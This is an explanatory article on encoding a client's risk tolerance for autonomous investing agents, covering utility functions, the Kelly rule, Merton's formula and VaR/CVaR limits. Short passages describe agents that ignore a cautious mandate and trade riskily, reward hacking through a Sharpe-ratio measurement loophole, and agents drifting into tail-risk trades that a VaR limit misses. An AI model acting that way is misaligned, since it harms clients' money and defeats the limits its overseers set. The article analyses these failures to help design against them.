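# Specifying risk tolerance as an objective for autonomous AI agents that manage money

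## What it means to give an investing agent a risk tolerance

An investing agent is a computer program that divides a client's money among assets such as stocks, bonds and cash, and trades without a person making each decision. Risk tolerance is how much uncertainty and loss the client is willing to accept for a higher expected return. A human adviser learns it in conversation and applies it with judgment, but a program needs it stated explicitly, for example as a formula, a number or a sentence. The choice of form affects what the program does. This now matters to retail investors as well as professional funds. In September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood gave its roughly 29 million customers access to agents that take instructions in plain English, as Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026).

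### The investing task

The task repeats at regular dates, often once per trading day. *GIFT* (2026), which presents a method for training trading agents, contains a compact statement of it. The agent receives market signals and a record of its current holdings. It then chooses portfolio weights, the fractions of the money to hold in each asset until the next date. The weights include cash, none is negative, and they add up to 1. Prices move, and the portfolio earns

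r = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ − c (|Δw₁| + |Δw₂| + … + |Δwₙ|),

where each w is a weight, each y is that asset's return, Δw is the change in a weight since the previous date, and c is the cost of trading.

Suppose an agent moves a portfolio from 50% stocks, 40% bonds and 10% cash to 60% stocks, 30% bonds and 10% cash. Stocks then rise 2% and bonds fall 1%, so the portfolio earns 1.2% − 0.3% = 0.9% before trading costs. The agent sold bonds worth 10% of the portfolio and bought stocks worth another 10%, so a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded takes away 0.02% of the portfolio and leaves a return of 0.88%.

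The information an agent receives can be narrow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2026) gave its agent its current portfolio weights, the past 60 days of returns on US stock sectors, and three indicators of market turbulence.

### Measuring risk on a short series

Three measures recur throughout the subject, and all can be defined using four invented yearly returns: +15%, −5%, −5% and +15%. The average return is 5%. Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, or their typical distance from the average. Each of these returns is 10 percentage points from the average, so volatility is 10%.

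Drawdown is a portfolio's percentage fall from its highest value so far. A client who starts with $100 has $115 after one year, $109.25 after two and $103.79 after three. The largest drawdown is the fall from $115 to $103.79, or 9.75%.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility. If cash earns 2%, a portfolio with an average return of 5% and volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3.

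| Portfolio | Yearly returns | Average | Volatility | Largest drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully invested | +15%, −5%, −5%, +15% | 5% | 10% | 9.75% | 0.3 |
| Same returns in another order | +15%, −5%, +15%, −5% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 0.3 |
| Half invested, half in cash | +8.5%, −1.5%, −1.5%, +8.5% | 3.5% | 5% | 2.98% | 0.3 |

The second row has a smaller drawdown only because the two bad years are no longer consecutive. The third row matters more for risk tolerance, because a client with half the money in cash suffers less than a third of the drawdown but has the same Sharpe ratio. The ratio measures how much return a portfolio earns per unit of risk, not how much risk to take. Sood and colleagues chose it as their agent's goal partly because it spared them from specifying a maximum risk tolerance. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, points out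 that the ratio also penalises large gains as much as large losses and suits only returns with a roughly normal distribution.

### Tolerance, capacity and forecast

Investment firms usually present the choice of risk as a range of profiles. Vanguard's *Investment portfolios* describes a range from income through balanced to growth portfolios, the last of which consist mostly of stocks and can fall sharply in the short term. FINRA's *Know Your Risk Tolerance* (2024), a guide from the body that oversees US brokers, contrasts growth with preservation of capital, where clients give up some return to protect the money they already have.

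Even cautious portfolios can lose money. According to Bionic Capital's *Market risk and reward* (2023), a portfolio of only US bonds returned an average of 5.07% a year from 1926 to 2022 and lost money in 17 of those 97 years. A portfolio with 10% in stocks and the rest in bonds lost money in only 13, but over 1973 and 1974 it lost 8.37%, while the bond portfolio lost 4.82%. Which portfolio is safer depends on whether the client is more concerned about frequent losses or large ones, so describing the client's risk tolerance as "conservative" isn't enough to choose between them.

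Risk tolerance is also easy to confuse with risk capacity, which is how much loss a client can afford given their income, savings, time horizon and need for cash. Official definitions often merge the two. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's glossary entry *Risk Tolerance* covers "ability and willingness" to lose money. FINRA's definition does too, although its guide later warns that the two differ.

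CFA Institute's *New Vistas in Risk Profiling* uses a thought experiment to separate risk tolerance from risk capacity. An investor named Christy puts away $1 million for ten years and will never need the money, so only her tolerance matters. Now suppose she must spend the whole sum on a single purchase at the end of the ten years. Her tolerance stays the same, but her capacity shrinks as the date approaches, slowly at first and then fast, until in the last days she should take no risk. If she must also withdraw $50,000 every year, a market fall cuts her capacity further, because each withdrawal then takes a larger share of what is left. The article concludes that capacity is the tighter constraint for most people. An agent that follows only Christy's tolerance will take too much risk for her as the purchase approaches.

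A forecast of how risky the market is belongs in neither category. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, the founding paper of modern portfolio theory, divided investing into two stages: forming beliefs about future returns, and choosing a portfolio based on those beliefs. Risk tolerance enters at the second stage. Suppose a client accepts a volatility of 10% and the agent can hold only stocks and cash. If the agent expects stocks to have a volatility of 20%, it should hold half the money in stocks; if it expects 40%, it should hold a quarter, even though the client's preference has not changed. A cautious portfolio is therefore weak evidence of a cautious mandate, because a pessimistic forecast can produce the same holdings. In Sood and colleagues' agent, the turbulence indicators inform beliefs about the market and are not part of the goal.

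### Two kinds of agent, and four places to write a preference

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, to increase the total reward. Sood and colleagues ran their agent through past market data day by day. A Sharpe ratio is calculated from a whole period of returns, so they used a variant that measures each day's contribution to the ratio as the daily reward. After training, the risk preference is encoded in the policy's numerical parameters. A client who becomes more cautious needs a newly trained agent, unless the designers made the risk setting one of its inputs.

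A language-model agent is a large language model that reads information and places trades or sets portfolio weights. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a loop in which such agents take in prices and news, draw on records of earlier trades, reason in text and issue orders. Usually nobody retrains the model for each client. Instead, the agent receives its risk mandate, a statement of how much risk it may or should take, as text alongside the news. The mandate's effect depends on what the model learned in earlier training about words like "aggressive". In some systems, the language model supplies forecasts and a conventional optimiser picks the weights, so the risk setting is part of the optimiser.

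A designer can write the preference down in four places.

- A utility function assigns a value to each level of wealth, and the agent chooses the portfolio with the highest average value.
- A limit marks what the agent may not do, whether the designer states it in terms of volatility, drawdown, a tail measure such as value at risk or conditional value at risk, or the exposure budgets that one system in the survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) applies before it releases an order.
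- A training reward builds the preference into what the agent learns, as in Coriat and Benhamou's *HARLF* (2025), where the reward is return minus weighted penalties for drawdown and volatility.
- An instruction in words states the preference as a person would, as in the pipeline of 44 agents that Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, place under an investment policy statement, the document that normally guides human portfolio managers.

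Working systems often combine these, and they can conflict. An agent told to pursue growth under a hard drawdown limit will invest for growth until its losses approach the limit, then become very cautious.

### How a preference goes wrong

In AI research, alignment is the problem of getting a system to do what its user wants when the user can state only part of it. A user who tells an agent to "make money", for example, has not specified how much risk to take. Markowitz showed that an agent that interprets this instruction as "maximise expected return" puts everything into the single asset with the highest expected return. If the agent can also sell short, meaning sell borrowed assets, it uses the proceeds to buy more of that asset, with no limit on the amount.

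*Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an optimiser will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this warning in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the agent's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could give up a little more of it in exchange for something the objective counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this need not be harmful in itself, and a second theorem gives the conditions under which it is.

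For an investing agent, safety is the obvious attribute that the objective leaves out. The theorem describes a relentless optimiser, but a language model told to "make money" may act less extremely and buy a sensible-looking mix of funds. That mix still carries a level of risk that came from the model's training and that neither the client nor, probably, the developer chose.

Stating a preference removes this gap but creates other problems, one of which is translating the preference into code. *TessPay* (2026), a proposal for payments by AI agents, gives the example of a client who wants a portfolio that is "medium-risk, diversified, monthly rebalance, no leverage", with strict risk limits. A programmer can code "no leverage" (no investing with borrowed money) directly, but "medium-risk" needs a number, and more than one number is reasonable. The weights in *HARLF*'s reward, for example,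 depend on the investor's needs, and the paper uses values between 0.5 and 2. Two sets of weights in that range could both pass for "medium" and still favor different portfolios in the invented series above, using the total return over the four years. With all three weights at 1, the half-cash portfolio scores 6.2 and the fully invested one −0.4. With a weight of 2 on return and 0.5 on each penalty, the half-cash portfolio scores 24.4 and the fully invested one 28.8.

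*Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the policy it leads to fails the user's expectations. By this definition, some requests cannot be translated correctly into an objective. For example, a client who expects stock-market returns without drawdowns will be disappointed whatever objective the designer writes.

An agent can also ignore its mandate. A language model may repeat the client's wish for caution in its explanation and then place a risky order anyway, because an instruction in a prompt does not block a trade. *TessPay* notes that without structured records, it is hard to establish afterwards what the user authorised and what the agent did.

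Finally, an agent can satisfy the letter of a preference but not its intent. Researchers call this reward hacking when the agent exploits a loophole in its reward. Kidd cites a finding that lengthening the measurement period can inflate a Sharpe ratio. When the invented series is measured every two years, the fully invested portfolio has two identical gains of 9.25% and zero volatility, although the client lived through a drawdown of almost 10%.

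More careful drafting helps with each of these failures but probably cannot remove them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts between people, which never cover every circumstance, and treats misspecification as fundamental, not merely the result of poor engineering. Human agents fill the gaps with shared norms about what would be wrongful. For example, an adviser told only to "make money" knows not to stake a client's retirement fund on one company.

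### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory shows what an agent would do if it followed a given objective exactly and the assumptions about the market held. Whether a real agent would follow its objective is a separate question. Simulations come closer to answering it, because researchers can change one risk setting, retrain the agent and compare the results, although the simulated market is simpler than the real one. Surveys of clients, and arguments about what clients ought to want, are relevant to choosing which risk preference to specify.

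Experiments on language models can isolate the effect of a mandate's wording by changing only the wording. However, they often use short hypothetical choices, and each result is specific to one model at one date. Most published tests used models older than the strongest models of late 2026.

A backtest runs a strategy on past market data. The prices are real, but information from the future can leak in, for instance when a news archive contains later corrections or when a language model was trained on text about the period. Reporting is also often incomplete. Of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, 50 reported separating the data used to build the system from later data used to test it, and 47 reported trading costs.

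Live trading keeps future information out of the test, but live records are short. For a strategy like the invented one, which earns 3% above cash with a volatility of 10%, distinguishing the average return from zero at the usual statistical standard would take about 44 years of data. Volatility can be measured much sooner: if it stays constant, half a year of daily returns is enough to estimate it with a typical error of about 6% of its value. A short live record can therefore show fairly well whether an agent took the intended amount of risk, but it is very weak evidence of how well the agent invests.

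## Theory: risk tolerance as a utility function

An agent with a utility function picks the portfolio with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the portfolio's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The shape of the function determines how much risk the agent takes, so anyone who chooses the function also chooses the agent's risk tolerance, knowingly or not.

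### Curvature and caution

Suppose a client with $100,000 can take a bet that leaves them with either $120,000 or $90,000, with equal probability. The average outcome is $105,000. If utility rises in a straight line with wealth, only the average matters and the agent accepts. If the curve flattens as wealth grows, which economists call risk aversion, each dollar gained adds less utility than each dollar lost takes away, and the agent may refuse.

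The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the client would value as highly as the bet. When utility is the logarithm of wealth, the certainty equivalent is the square root of 120,000 × 90,000, or $103,923. The risk premium is the average outcome minus the certainty equivalent, or $1,077. *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes it as the most that a person would give up to avoid the risk.

John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow developed the standard measure of curvature in the 1960s. It cannot be the second derivative alone, because doubling every utility value doubles that derivative without changing any choice. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, give Pratt's solution, which is to divide by the slope: −U″(W)/U′(W), where W is wealth. Multiplying by wealth gives relative risk aversion, the coefficient gamma:

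γ = −W U″(W) / U′(W).

For a small risk, the premium as a fraction of wealth is roughly γ/2 times the variance of the percentage outcome. Log utility has a γ of 1, and for the bet above this approximation gives $1,071, close to the exact figure. It is less accurate when the utility function is strongly curved. At a γ of 10, it gives $10,714, while the exact premium is $8,573. *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (Pratt, 2013; first published in 1964) covers both the local measure of risk aversion and the premium for a risk of any size.

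A higher gamma leads to a smaller holding of stocks when the alternative is a safe asset. This relationship is less dependable when every option is risky. Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, argued that the Arrow-Pratt measures are too weak for such comparisons and proposed a stricter ordering for insurance and finance problems where those measures give ambiguous answers.

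### Constant relative risk aversion

The most common utility function in portfolio theory keeps gamma the same at every level of wealth:

U(W) = W^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log W when γ = 1.

A client with this function who refuses a bet on 10% of their wealth would refuse it whether they owned $10,000 or $10 million. When wealth halves, an extra dollar becomes 2^γ times as valuable, which is twice as valuable at a gamma of 1, 32 times at 5 and 1,024 times at 10.

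The certainty equivalent of the bet falls as gamma rises, from $103,923 at a gamma of 1 to $102,857 at 2, $99,920 at 5 and $96,427 at 10. The client already has $100,000 and so would narrowly refuse the bet at a gamma of 5.

### How much to hold in stocks

Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, derived a portfolio from gamma. His investor divides wealth between a risky asset (here, stocks), with expected return μ and volatility σ, and a safe asset that earns r. The investor can trade continuously without costs and spends some of the money along the way.

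A short derivation shows where the answer comes from. With a share w of wealth in stocks, the portfolio's expected return is r + w(μ − r) and its variance is w²σ². Over a short interval the risk is small, so the cost of risk is γ/2 times the variance. The certainty equivalent, expressed as a rate of return, is therefore

r + w(μ − r) − (γ/2) w²σ².

The reward for holding stocks grows in proportion to w, but the cost of risk grows with its square. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives μ − r − γwσ² = 0, and so

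w* = (μ − r) / (γσ²).

Suppose stocks earn 5% a year more than cash and have a volatility of 18%. Then w* is 0.05 / (0.18² × gamma), or about 1.54 / gamma. A client with a gamma of 1 should hold 154% of their wealth in stocks, borrowing the extra 54%. Raising gamma alone lowers the share to 77% at a gamma of 2, 31% at 5 and 15% at 10, with the rest in cash.

Merton solved the full lifetime problem and found that the share depends on neither wealth nor the time remaining, provided that gamma is constant and price changes are independent of earlier ones. Christy, the investor who must make a single large purchase in ten years, would therefore hold the same share in stocks on the last day as on the first, because gamma expresses her tolerance for risk but not her shrinking capacity for loss. A designer could account for that capacity by measuring utility only on wealth above the cost of the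 purchase.

"Wealth" in the formula means everything the client owns. If a client with a gamma of 5 keeps $100,000 in the agent's account and $900,000 in cash elsewhere, the formula gives a stock holding of about $309,000. An agent that applies the formula only to the account would buy about $31,000.

### Mean-variance and exponential utility

Mean-variance utility scores a portfolio directly as its average return minus γ/2 times its variance. It grew out of Markowitz's 1952 paper, which treated expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable. Because the score uses percentage returns, the best share to hold in stocks is the same for rich and poor clients. For small risks, mean-variance utility agrees with constant relative risk aversion and gives the same formula for that share.

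Expected utility and mean-variance scoring can disagree badly when risks are lopsided. For example, an asset that returns 1,000% with a probability of 1% and zero otherwise cannot lose money, so anyone who prefers more wealth to less should choose it over cash with a return of zero. Its average return is 10%, but its variance is 0.99, so a mean-variance agent with a gamma of 2 gives it a score of −0.89 and prefers the cash, which scores zero. An agent that trades options or other assets with rare large gains could make this mistake in practice.

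Exponential utility, −e^(−aW), keeps absolute risk aversion constant. Over a short period, the agent puts a fixed number of dollars into stocks, (μ − r)/(aσ²), whatever the client's wealth. For a client with $100,000 and a coefficient a of 0.00005, the agent puts about $31,000 in stocks. If the client's wealth grows to $1 million, the agent still holds about $31,000 in stocks, or 3% of the client's wealth. If the client's wealth falls to $20,000, the agent borrows to keep the same position. Merton solved this case too, and called it "behaviorially less plausible" than constant relative risk aversion.

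Exponential utility remains popular in machine learning because its certainty equivalent has a simple form. In *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019) trained an agent to maximise −(1/γ) log E[e^(−γR)], where R is the return and E means the average over outcomes. The agent divided money among 30 simulated assets, and those with higher average returns were riskier. As the researchers raised γ from 0.1 to 10, returns became more consistent but lower on average. At low γ, the agent almost ignored variance.

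Gamma in that formula measures absolute risk aversion, so a value of 5 there is not comparable with a value of 5 in Merton's. Its effect also depends on the units used for returns. If a programmer switches returns from fractions to percentages and leaves gamma unchanged, the agent becomes 100 times as risk-averse.

### The Kelly rule

Kelly (1956) arrived at log utility differently in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. He imagined a gambler who receives tips over a private wire, each right with probability q and wrong with probability p, and can bet on them at even odds. Betting everything each time maximises the gambler's expected wealth, but a single wrong tip leaves him with nothing, so he goes broke with probability one if he continues indefinitely.

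Kelly instead let the gambler bet a fixed fraction f. Over many bets, the logarithm of wealth grows at an average rate of

q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f),

which is highest when f = q − p. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, works through a coin that wins 53% of the time. The best bet is 6% of current wealth, which takes about 385 bets to double the gambler's money. Above about 12%, wealth eventually shrinks towards zero even though every single bet is favourable.

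For stocks that follow Merton's assumptions, the growth rate is r + w(μ − r) − w²σ²/2. This is the certainty equivalent above with a gamma of 1, so the Kelly share is the same as the Merton share for log utility. In the stock example that share is 154%, and holding it makes typical wealth grow 3.9% a year faster than cash.

Investors who find this too risky often use fractional Kelly, holding a fraction c of the Kelly share. Substituting w = c(μ − r)/σ² into the growth rate gives

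growth above cash = ((μ − r)²/σ²) (c − c²/2),

which is c(2 − c) times the maximum. Half Kelly keeps three quarters of the extra growth with half the volatility. Double Kelly keeps none of it. In the stock example, a client with 309% in stocks would bear a volatility of 56% for the same typical growth as cash.

Betting a fraction c of the full Kelly amount amounts to setting gamma to 1/c. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, notes that half Kelly corresponds to the utility function −1/W, which has a gamma of 2. The match is exact when wealth follows a lognormal distribution, as in Merton's model, and approximate otherwise.

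The gain in safety is larger than the halved volatility suggests. With a risk-free rate of zero, Thorp shows that the chance of ever falling to a share x of starting wealth is

x^(2/c − 1).

The chance of losing half the money at some point is therefore one half at full Kelly and (1/2)³, or one eighth, at half Kelly. The chance of doubling the money before halving it is two thirds at full Kelly and eight ninths at half Kelly. In Thorp's experience, most people strongly prefer half Kelly or something close to it.

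These formulas assume that prices never jump and that investors can borrow at the same rate they earn on cash. Thorp's rough estimates for the US stock market gave a Kelly share of 222%, which fell to 133% when borrowing cost two percentage points more than the safe rate. He also points to October 1987, when US stocks fell 23% in one day. An investor with 200% of their wealth in stocks would have ended that day with 285% in stocks, because they would have lost almost half of their own money while their debt stayed the same. An agent that follows the Kelly formula therefore needs a separate cap on borrowing.

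Ziemba reports a simulation of how much an investor's wealth can fluctuate even without borrowing. Investors started with $1,000 and made 700 independent bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. The simulation ran 1,000 times for each strategy.

| Result | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs ending above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
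| Runs ending above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Many trading agents follow the Kelly rule because they are trained to maximize log returns. *Cost-Sensitive Portfolio Selection via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports that most existing methods that ignore trading costs use the log return as the reward. Log returns are convenient because they add up from one day to the next, but a designer who chooses them for that reason also sets the client's gamma to 1. With that gamma, an agent that cannot borrow will often put everything into risky assets.

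Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient λ times the variance of the log return. Under Merton's assumptions, this is the same as setting gamma to 1 + 2λ, so a λ of 0.5 gives half Kelly and a λ of 2 gives a gamma of 5. They also prove that the penalty reduces the growth rate by at most 9λ/4 per period. For daily trading, this bound is too loose to be useful unless λ is tiny. At a λ of 0.5, it would allow the loss of two thirds of the client's wealth every day. The Merton formula gives a more useful estimate for the same λ, a loss of one quarter of the extra growth.

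### Does reason require maximum growth?

Over time, the probability that the Kelly strategy is ahead of any essentially different strategy approaches one. Some of its supporters have taken this as a reason for every long-term investor to use it. The economist Paul Samuelson disagreed for decades. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 paper, Samuelson (2011) concedes that the Kelly investor will almost surely beat someone who acts on "my own tastes for risk", but argues that finishing ahead need not be what the investor wants.

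The stock example shows how both claims can be true. For a client with a gamma of 2, the certainty equivalent of the full Kelly portfolio is 7.7% − 7.7% = 0 above cash, so the client values it the same as cash. This holds whether the horizon is one year or a thousand, even though the portfolio almost surely ends up far ahead over a long horizon. A client with a gamma of 5 dislikes it as much as a sure loss of 11.6% a year relative to cash. The probability of a terrible result shrinks as the horizon grows, but the harm such a result does to average utility grows fast enough to offset this.

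Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, prove a general version of this. (This Samuelson is Larry, a different economist.) They study investors who choose a fixed strategy for a long horizon. The typical mix of good and bad years determines the choice under log utility, but under any other constant gamma the choice depends on an atypical mix whose probability vanishes as the horizon grows. Investors more cautious than the Kelly rule plan for unusually bad luck, and bolder investors plan for unusually good luck.

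Each of these investors holds a Kelly portfolio for a distorted forecast. In the stock example, a client with a gamma of 5 acts like a Kelly investor who expects stocks to beat cash by only 1%. Eden and colleagues do not say whether basing decisions on such unlikely events is reasonable, and they note that other philosophers and economists disagree about it.

Ziemba, a supporter of the Kelly strategy, accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct but argues that they do not reduce the strategy's practical value. He cites Markowitz's view that if one portfolio eventually overtakes another and stays ahead forever, it is fair to say that the first does better in the long run. Markowitz added that an investor with a finite life and spending needs is not obliged to choose that portfolio.

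A stronger claim is that log utility has nothing to do with taste. Kelly wrote that his gambler's reason for maximising the logarithm "has nothing to do with the value function" attached to money, and comes from the fact that logarithms add up over repeated bets. He said that a gambler who could bet only one dollar a week and could not reinvest the winnings should maximise expected money instead. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* develops this idea and argues that the growth rate one person experiences over time is a better foundation than a freely chosen utility function, which can justify reckless behaviour.

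There is some evidence that people respond to this distinction. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants behaved roughly as if they had log utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, and roughly as if they had linear utility when gambles added to or subtracted from it. But this is evidence only of how those participants chose, and a client can want less risk than the Kelly rule takes without making a logical error. Kelly conceded in 1956 that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right answer depends on how the gambler values being broke or rich.

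Samuelson therefore seems right that maximizing growth is a preference. The Kelly share is still useful as an upper limit, because a client who exceeds it accepts both more volatility and lower typical growth. Only someone attracted by a small chance of enormous wealth has a reason to exceed it.

### When the forecast is wrong

The portfolio depends on both gamma and a forecast. Suppose the agent still expects stocks to beat cash by 5%, but the true premium is 3%. The agent's portfolio does not change, but the client's expected return is quite different from the one calculated from the formula.

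| Gamma | Share in stocks | Growth above cash, premium 5% | Growth above cash, premium 3% | Chance of ever halving, premium 5% | Chance of ever halving, premium 3% | Gamma that fits the share at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 50% | 87% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 77% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 12.5% | 38% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 31% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 3% | 3 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.7% | 0.4% | under 0.001% | 0.05% | 6 |

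Growth is the typical long-run rate, and the chances of halving assume that cash earns nothing. The last column shows the gamma for which the agent's portfolio would be correct given the true premium. The forecast error in effect multiplies every client's gamma by 3/5, so a client who asked for a gamma of 5 gets the portfolio that suits a gamma of 3.

The harm is greatest for bold clients. With a true premium of 3%, the agents with gammas of 1 and 5 produce the same typical growth, 0.8% a year, but the agent with a gamma of 1 has five times the volatility and an 87% chance of halving the client's money at some point. The agent with a gamma of 2 loses less than 3% of the maximum growth available, because its caution happens to offset most of the mistake. If the true premium were only 2.5%, the agent with a gamma of 1 would hold twice the Kelly allocation, and its typical growth would be no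 higher than the return on cash.

A mistake of this size is hard to avoid. With a volatility of 18%, a century of yearly returns still leaves a typical error of 1.8 percentage points in the estimated average. Thorp adds that investors' estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, partly because a strategy may have done well in past data by chance, and partly because successful strategies attract competitors. He recommends betting less than full Kelly for this reason alone, and estimates that betting between half and full Kelly gives up at most about a quarter of the growth.

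A gamma of 2 can therefore represent either a moderately cautious client or a Kelly investor who doubts the forecast. A designer should keep the adjustment for caution separate from the adjustment for doubt. A moderately cautious client whose agent has a doubtful forecast needs both, and a single gamma doesn't show whether it already includes one of them.

### Small gambles and loss aversion

Estimating a client's gamma from their choices about small bets can give absurd results. Many people would refuse a coin toss in which they could lose $100 or win $110. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that if this refusal comes from the curvature of utility over wealth, someone who refuses the bet at every level of wealth must also refuse a coin toss in which they could lose $1,000 or win any amount.

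The proof requires only that the utility curve never gets steeper as wealth rises. Take the utility lost with the first $100 as one unit. The refusal means that the next $110 of gains is worth at most one unit. The same argument at a higher level of wealth shows that the following $110 is worth at most 10/11 of a unit, the one after that at most (10/11)², and so on. All possible gains together are therefore worth at most 1 / (1 − 10/11) = 11 units. Each further $100 of losses reduces utility by more, and the same reasoning shows that losing $1,000 reduces it by at least 14 units, which no gain can offset.

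The consequences for an investing agent are just as strange. A client with $100,000 who is exactly indifferent to the $100 bet has a gamma of about 91, and an agent using that value would put 1.7% of the client's wealth in stocks. A client with a gamma of 2 would accept the bet if it paid just over $100.20. When the stakes are small, a client with any plausible gamma behaves almost as if they had no risk aversion.

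Samuelson had made a related argument in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). A colleague of his had refused a single coin toss to win $200 or lose $100 but said he would accept 100 of them. Samuelson showed that someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach cannot consistently accept the series. The colleague's position still has some appeal, since the chance of losing money over 100 tosses is less than 1 in 2,000. Both arguments can be read as showing that refusing the single bet was the mistake.

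Rabin's result applies when utility depends only on final wealth and the client would refuse the small bet over a wide range of wealth, so it does not refute expected utility in general. Some economists avoid it by making utility depend separately on initial wealth and on the gain or loss. Even if people do not behave as the theory describes, a client might still want an agent that does, just as people use calculators to avoid their own arithmetic errors. The safest conclusion is that a designer should estimate gamma from choices involving a large part of the client's wealth.

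Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains the refusal differently. People judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, such as the amount they started with, and give losses more weight. If a loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain, the $100 bet is worth 110 − 200 = −90 and the client refuses. The theory avoids the absurdity because the same client accepts a coin toss that loses $1,000 or wins $2,500.

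An agent could maximise this kind of value too, but it would need to know how often the client compares the account with the reference point, as well as how loss-averse the client is. In the stock example, average gains relative to cash are about 1.05 times average losses when the client checks daily, about twice average losses when they check yearly, and almost ten times average losses when they check once every ten years. A client who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains should therefore avoid stocks if they check daily, but buy them readily if they check once a decade.

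People also weigh probabilities unevenly. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, describes people as cautious about unlikely losses but risk-seeking when a large loss is likely. An agent that copied this trait might gamble with an account already in trouble to try to recover its losses. Some clients would do the same with their own money, but probably few would ask an agent in advance to do it.

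## Theory: risk tolerance as a limit on losses

A designer can also give the agent a risk limit instead of a utility function. The agent then looks for the highest expected return among portfolios whose risk does not exceed that limit. "Lose no more than 10%" is one such mandate. To code it, the designer must choose how to measure the loss, and two measures that sound alike can lead an agent to opposite choices.

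### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a stated small probability. Let L be the loss over some period, with a gain counting as a negative loss. The 95% VaR is the smallest number z for which

P(L ≤ z) ≥ 0.95.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If yearly returns follow a normal distribution with an average of 5% and a volatility of 10%, the 95% VaR is a loss of 11.4% and the 95% CVaR is a loss of 15.6%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to calculate both at once:

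CVaR = the minimum over z of z + E[max(L − z, 0)] / 0.05.

The z that gives the minimum is the VaR. A computer can search for z and the portfolio weights together, often by linear programming, so a CVaR limit is practical even for portfolios with many assets.

With normal returns the choice between the measures hardly matters, because a portfolio's average and volatility determine both. It matters a great deal for lopsided trades. Suppose a trade gains 2% with a probability of 0.96 and loses 30% with a probability of 0.04. Its average return is 1.92% − 1.2% = 0.72%. The trade makes money in more than 95% of cases, so its 95% VaR is −2%, which means no loss at all. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% in which it loses 30% and another 1% in which it gains 2%, so the CVaR is

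(0.04 × 30% − 0.01 × 2%) / 0.05 = 23.6%.

Splitting the 2% outcome this way follows the definition in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) for cases where one outcome straddles the 5% mark. Such cases are common when an agent works from a finite list of scenarios.

An agent that maximises average return under a VaR limit has a strong incentive to take this trade, and the limit never restricts its size. If the agent borrows at no interest to double the position, the average return rises to 1.44% and the VaR improves to −4%, but the client now has a 4% chance of losing 60%. A CVaR limit of 5% would allow the agent to put only about 21% of the account into the trade. Real trades with this shape are easy to find. Selling insurance against a market crash, for example, brings in small, regular payments and occasionally a huge loss. A trained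 agent can end up making such trades without any notion of evading the limit, because training favours whatever earns more reward and the limit does not penalise these losses.

### Why VaR can penalise diversification

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures that have all four "coherent".

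- Monotonicity: a portfolio that does at least as well as another in every case is no riskier.
- Translation invariance: adding $1,000 in cash lowers the risk by $1,000.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every position doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions held together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not, because it lacks the last property. If the agent splits the money equally between two independent trades like the one above, the chance that at least one fails is 7.84%. This is above 5%, so the VaR now includes the loss from a single failure.

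| Portfolio | Average return | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one trade | 0.72% | −2% (a gain) | 23.6% |
| Half in each of two | 0.72% | 14% | 14.5% |

A 10% VaR limit would therefore allow the concentrated portfolio and forbid the diversified one, even though both have the same average return and the diversified one is much less likely to lose 30%.

A CVaR limit is still only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. If the agent makes this trade daily and estimates risk from the last 60 days, there is a 9% chance that those days include no losses. The estimated CVaR is then −2%, the same as the VaR.

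### The VaR-limited investor

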